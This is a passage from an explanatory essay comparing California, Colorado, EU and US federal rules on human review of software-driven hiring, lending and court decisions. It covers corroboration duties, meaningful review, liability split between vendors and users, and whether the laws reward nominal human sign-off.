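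A separate California law, SB 947, deals with dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In 2025 he vetoed an earlier, broader version, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would also have covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he vetoed it partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

Under SB 947, employers may not "rely solely" on software to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). An employer that "primarily relies" on software must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily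 on software and that a human corroborated the result.

A manager who took ten seconds to confirm a dismissal, like the loan officer, would hardly have time to corroborate it. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the employer could argue that the software was only one factor and no corroboration was needed. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Earlier drafts would have let workers sue, but the final digest mentions enforcement only by the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

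### Colorado's rule applies even when a person reviews

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the replacement, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as one about a job or a loan. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or narrowing the options.

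Under this test, having a human reviewer doesn't automatically exempt a decision from the law. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a company might be exempt if its reviewer studied every output and the relevant inputs and then used independent judgment. The ten-second refusal clearly doesn't meet those conditions.

The lender must therefore tell the applicant within 30 days what part the software played and how to request more information. She can also ask for "meaningful human review". The law requires the reviewer to be trained and to have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". The loan officer's ten seconds don't meet this standard, so the lender can't present them as the review the applicant asked for.

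The lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), rules adopted on 19 November let companies consider the cost of a review, the potential harm to the consumer and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to offer a review must support its decision with specific evidence. Many rejected job applicants could be denied a review, since an employer with 950 rejections can plausibly say it lacks the staff to reconsider them all.

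It is hard to prove that a score influenced a reviewer, so the first draft of Colorado's rules, from August 2026, shifted the burden of proof to the company. The state would have presumed influence if the decision-maker saw a score and the outcome was consistent with it, though the company could rebut this with evidence of independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that a revised draft in October also contained a rebuttable presumption.

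This kind of presumption will sometimes be wrong. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges agreed with the risk score 70% of the time even when they couldn't see it. But it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company, because it can record its reviewers' first assessments before they see a score, while an applicant can't obtain evidence of what a reviewer was thinking.

A larger gap in Colorado's law is its exemption for tools that only organise or present information for human review, without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference. A recruiter who rejects someone after reading an inaccurate AI summary of an interview might therefore have no obligations to the applicant under this law, even if the summary was the reason for the rejection.

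The state can't enforce the law yet. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### The EU AI Act

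The EU's AI Act regulates how companies and public bodies build and use "high-risk" systems, so its rules don't depend only on whether a person took part in a decision. High-risk uses include filtering job applications, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and helping judges research or interpret the facts and the law. The list does not include a fund's search for start-ups.

Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

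Awareness of the risk is a weak remedy on its own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory tool even though the researchers had warned them. The duties on design and support are more promising, because a regulator can check whether the software shows the underlying documents and whether the employer gives reviewers time to read them.

The ten-second click wouldn't by itself prove a violation of the AI Act, because one hurried decision may be an employee's lapse. But if the lender assigned each loan officer 400 refusals a day to review, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the lender hadn't given them the support they needed.

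Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a loan officer's involvement, however brief or thorough, wouldn't remove the right. Article 86 could therefore fill the gap the GDPR leaves when software strongly influences a genuine human decision.

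The act's preamble says that AI may support judges' decision-making but not replace it, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from rulings, aren't high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and courts, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A rejected applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either, and will have to use the GDPR until then. The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the amendment also delayed the rules that classify these systems. Older guides still give August 2026 as the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the duties on oversight.

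### US federal law

No general federal law requires a human to decide on a job or loan application. Federal law focuses more on whether a decision discriminates and, for credit, on the reasons for it.

The federal government has retreated from disparate impact as a basis for discrimination claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later moved to close its remaining disparate impact complaints. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. But Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue on their own. They are less likely to get help from an agency that can demand a company's data.

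Federal rules require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender has to identify the main factors that lowered her score. This duty is the same whether software refused the loan, a loan officer approved the refusal after ten seconds, or the officer studied the file for an hour, so adding a reviewer doesn't relieve the lender of it.

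### Vendor, user or signatory

The organisation that uses the software is answerable under all these laws. They differ mainly in how far they also reach the vendor.

| Law | Company that made the score or tool | Organisation that used it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Liable if it controls the data and its score is the decision, as at SCHUFA | Liable for its own decisions and use of data |
| UK data act | Depends on whether its score counts as a decision | Must provide the safeguards |
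| California privacy rules | Mainly bound through its contract with the business | Must give notice, opt-outs and access |
| California SB 947 | No main duties | Employer must have a human corroborate |
| Colorado | Must supply documentation; shares liability for discrimination | Must give notice and review; shares liability for discrimination |
| EU AI Act | Responsible for design, testing and instructions | Responsible for staffing, monitoring and use |
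| US credit law | Usually not responsible for the lender's notice | Lender must give the reasons |

Since the SCHUFA ruling, the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR fall on credit bureaus as well as lenders, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The most serious breaches of the GDPR can cost a company €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people harmed by a breach can also claim compensation.

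Colorado divides liability more explicitly. If a decision violates the state's discrimination laws, a court allocates fault between the vendor and the user according to what each did wrong. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault because its model penalised older people, and the employer 30% at fault because it ignored complaints. The vendor's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's part in the discrimination, so a large vendor can't pass its $70,000 on to a small employer. The vendor isn't liable if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor hadn't intended, advertised or agreed to.

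Colorado's approach fits the problem of many hands better than a search for a single decision-maker does. It also goes further than the agent theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, since the applicant doesn't have to show that the vendor acted as the employer's agent. But the Colorado law gives her no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties on notice and review, and until 2030 he generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before taking action.

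An employee who approves an algorithm's recommendation is rarely liable under these laws. A judge who signs an AI draft can have the ruling appealed or face disciplinary proceedings, but a loan officer normally acts for her employer, so regulators pursue the company. That is fair if the company gave her only ten seconds per file. The employer can still discipline her for a careless review, so she may be blamed at work for errors she had little power to prevent, even when she isn't legally liable.

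### Do these rules reward a nominal human?

When human involvement exempts a company from a rule, the company has a reason to add a person as cheaply as possible. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, confirming each refusal in ten seconds takes 278 hours, or about seven weeks of one employee's time. Reviewing each for five minutes takes 8,333 hours, or about four years. If regulators can't tell the two apart, a lender that only confirms refusals avoids the duties of automated decision-making with one-thirtieth of the staff time. A competitor that openly automates its refusals has to comply with those duties, although its applicants are treated no worse.

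This objection is strongest against California's privacy rules, which don't cover the software at all if a reviewer meets the three conditions. The GDPR and the UK act have the same structure. Adding a reviewer helps a company much less in Colorado, because the law still applies if the software influenced the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act will also apply to decisions that people make with the help of software.

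Defenders can reply that the detailed definitions all require the reviewer to have authority and information and to do some analysis, so a nominal human doesn't meet any of them. The Uber ruling shows that judges will check whether a company's review matches its description. Response times make this easier to check, and a lender that knows a court may see its logs has a reason to give reviewers more time. The definitions also protect the reviewer, because if the law requires her to examine the evidence, she can tell a manager who demands 400 files a day that the company is breaking the law.

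That reply works only if someone checks. The Uber drivers had help from a union and a campaign group, but a rejected loan applicant usually has neither. A lender can also make a poor review look better by keeping each file open for five minutes. Regulators would learn more from whether reviewers catch planted errors than from how long they take, but none of these laws specifically requires companies to plant any.

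Even a sincere review can make decisions worse if the software is already accurate. The definitions cover what a reviewer knows, reads and may do, but they don't require the company to show that she makes fewer mistakes than the software alone. Green's proposal that agencies first show their oversight works would address this.

Reviewing refusals on request is easier to defend than having someone click on every file. People who contest a refusal often have information the software lacks, such as the fact that a missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. If the tool was wrong in 30% of contested cases, the same reviewer would reduce its errors from 300 to 245 in every 1,000. Review on request also takes less staff time. If one in 50 refused borrowers asked for a review, the 278 hours the lender spends on ten-second clicks would allow more than eight minutes for each request.

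The drawback is that people have to ask for a review. They probably won't if they don't know that software scored them, can't understand the notice or expect to lose again, and they may be the people the software treated worst. A lender could partly correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals.
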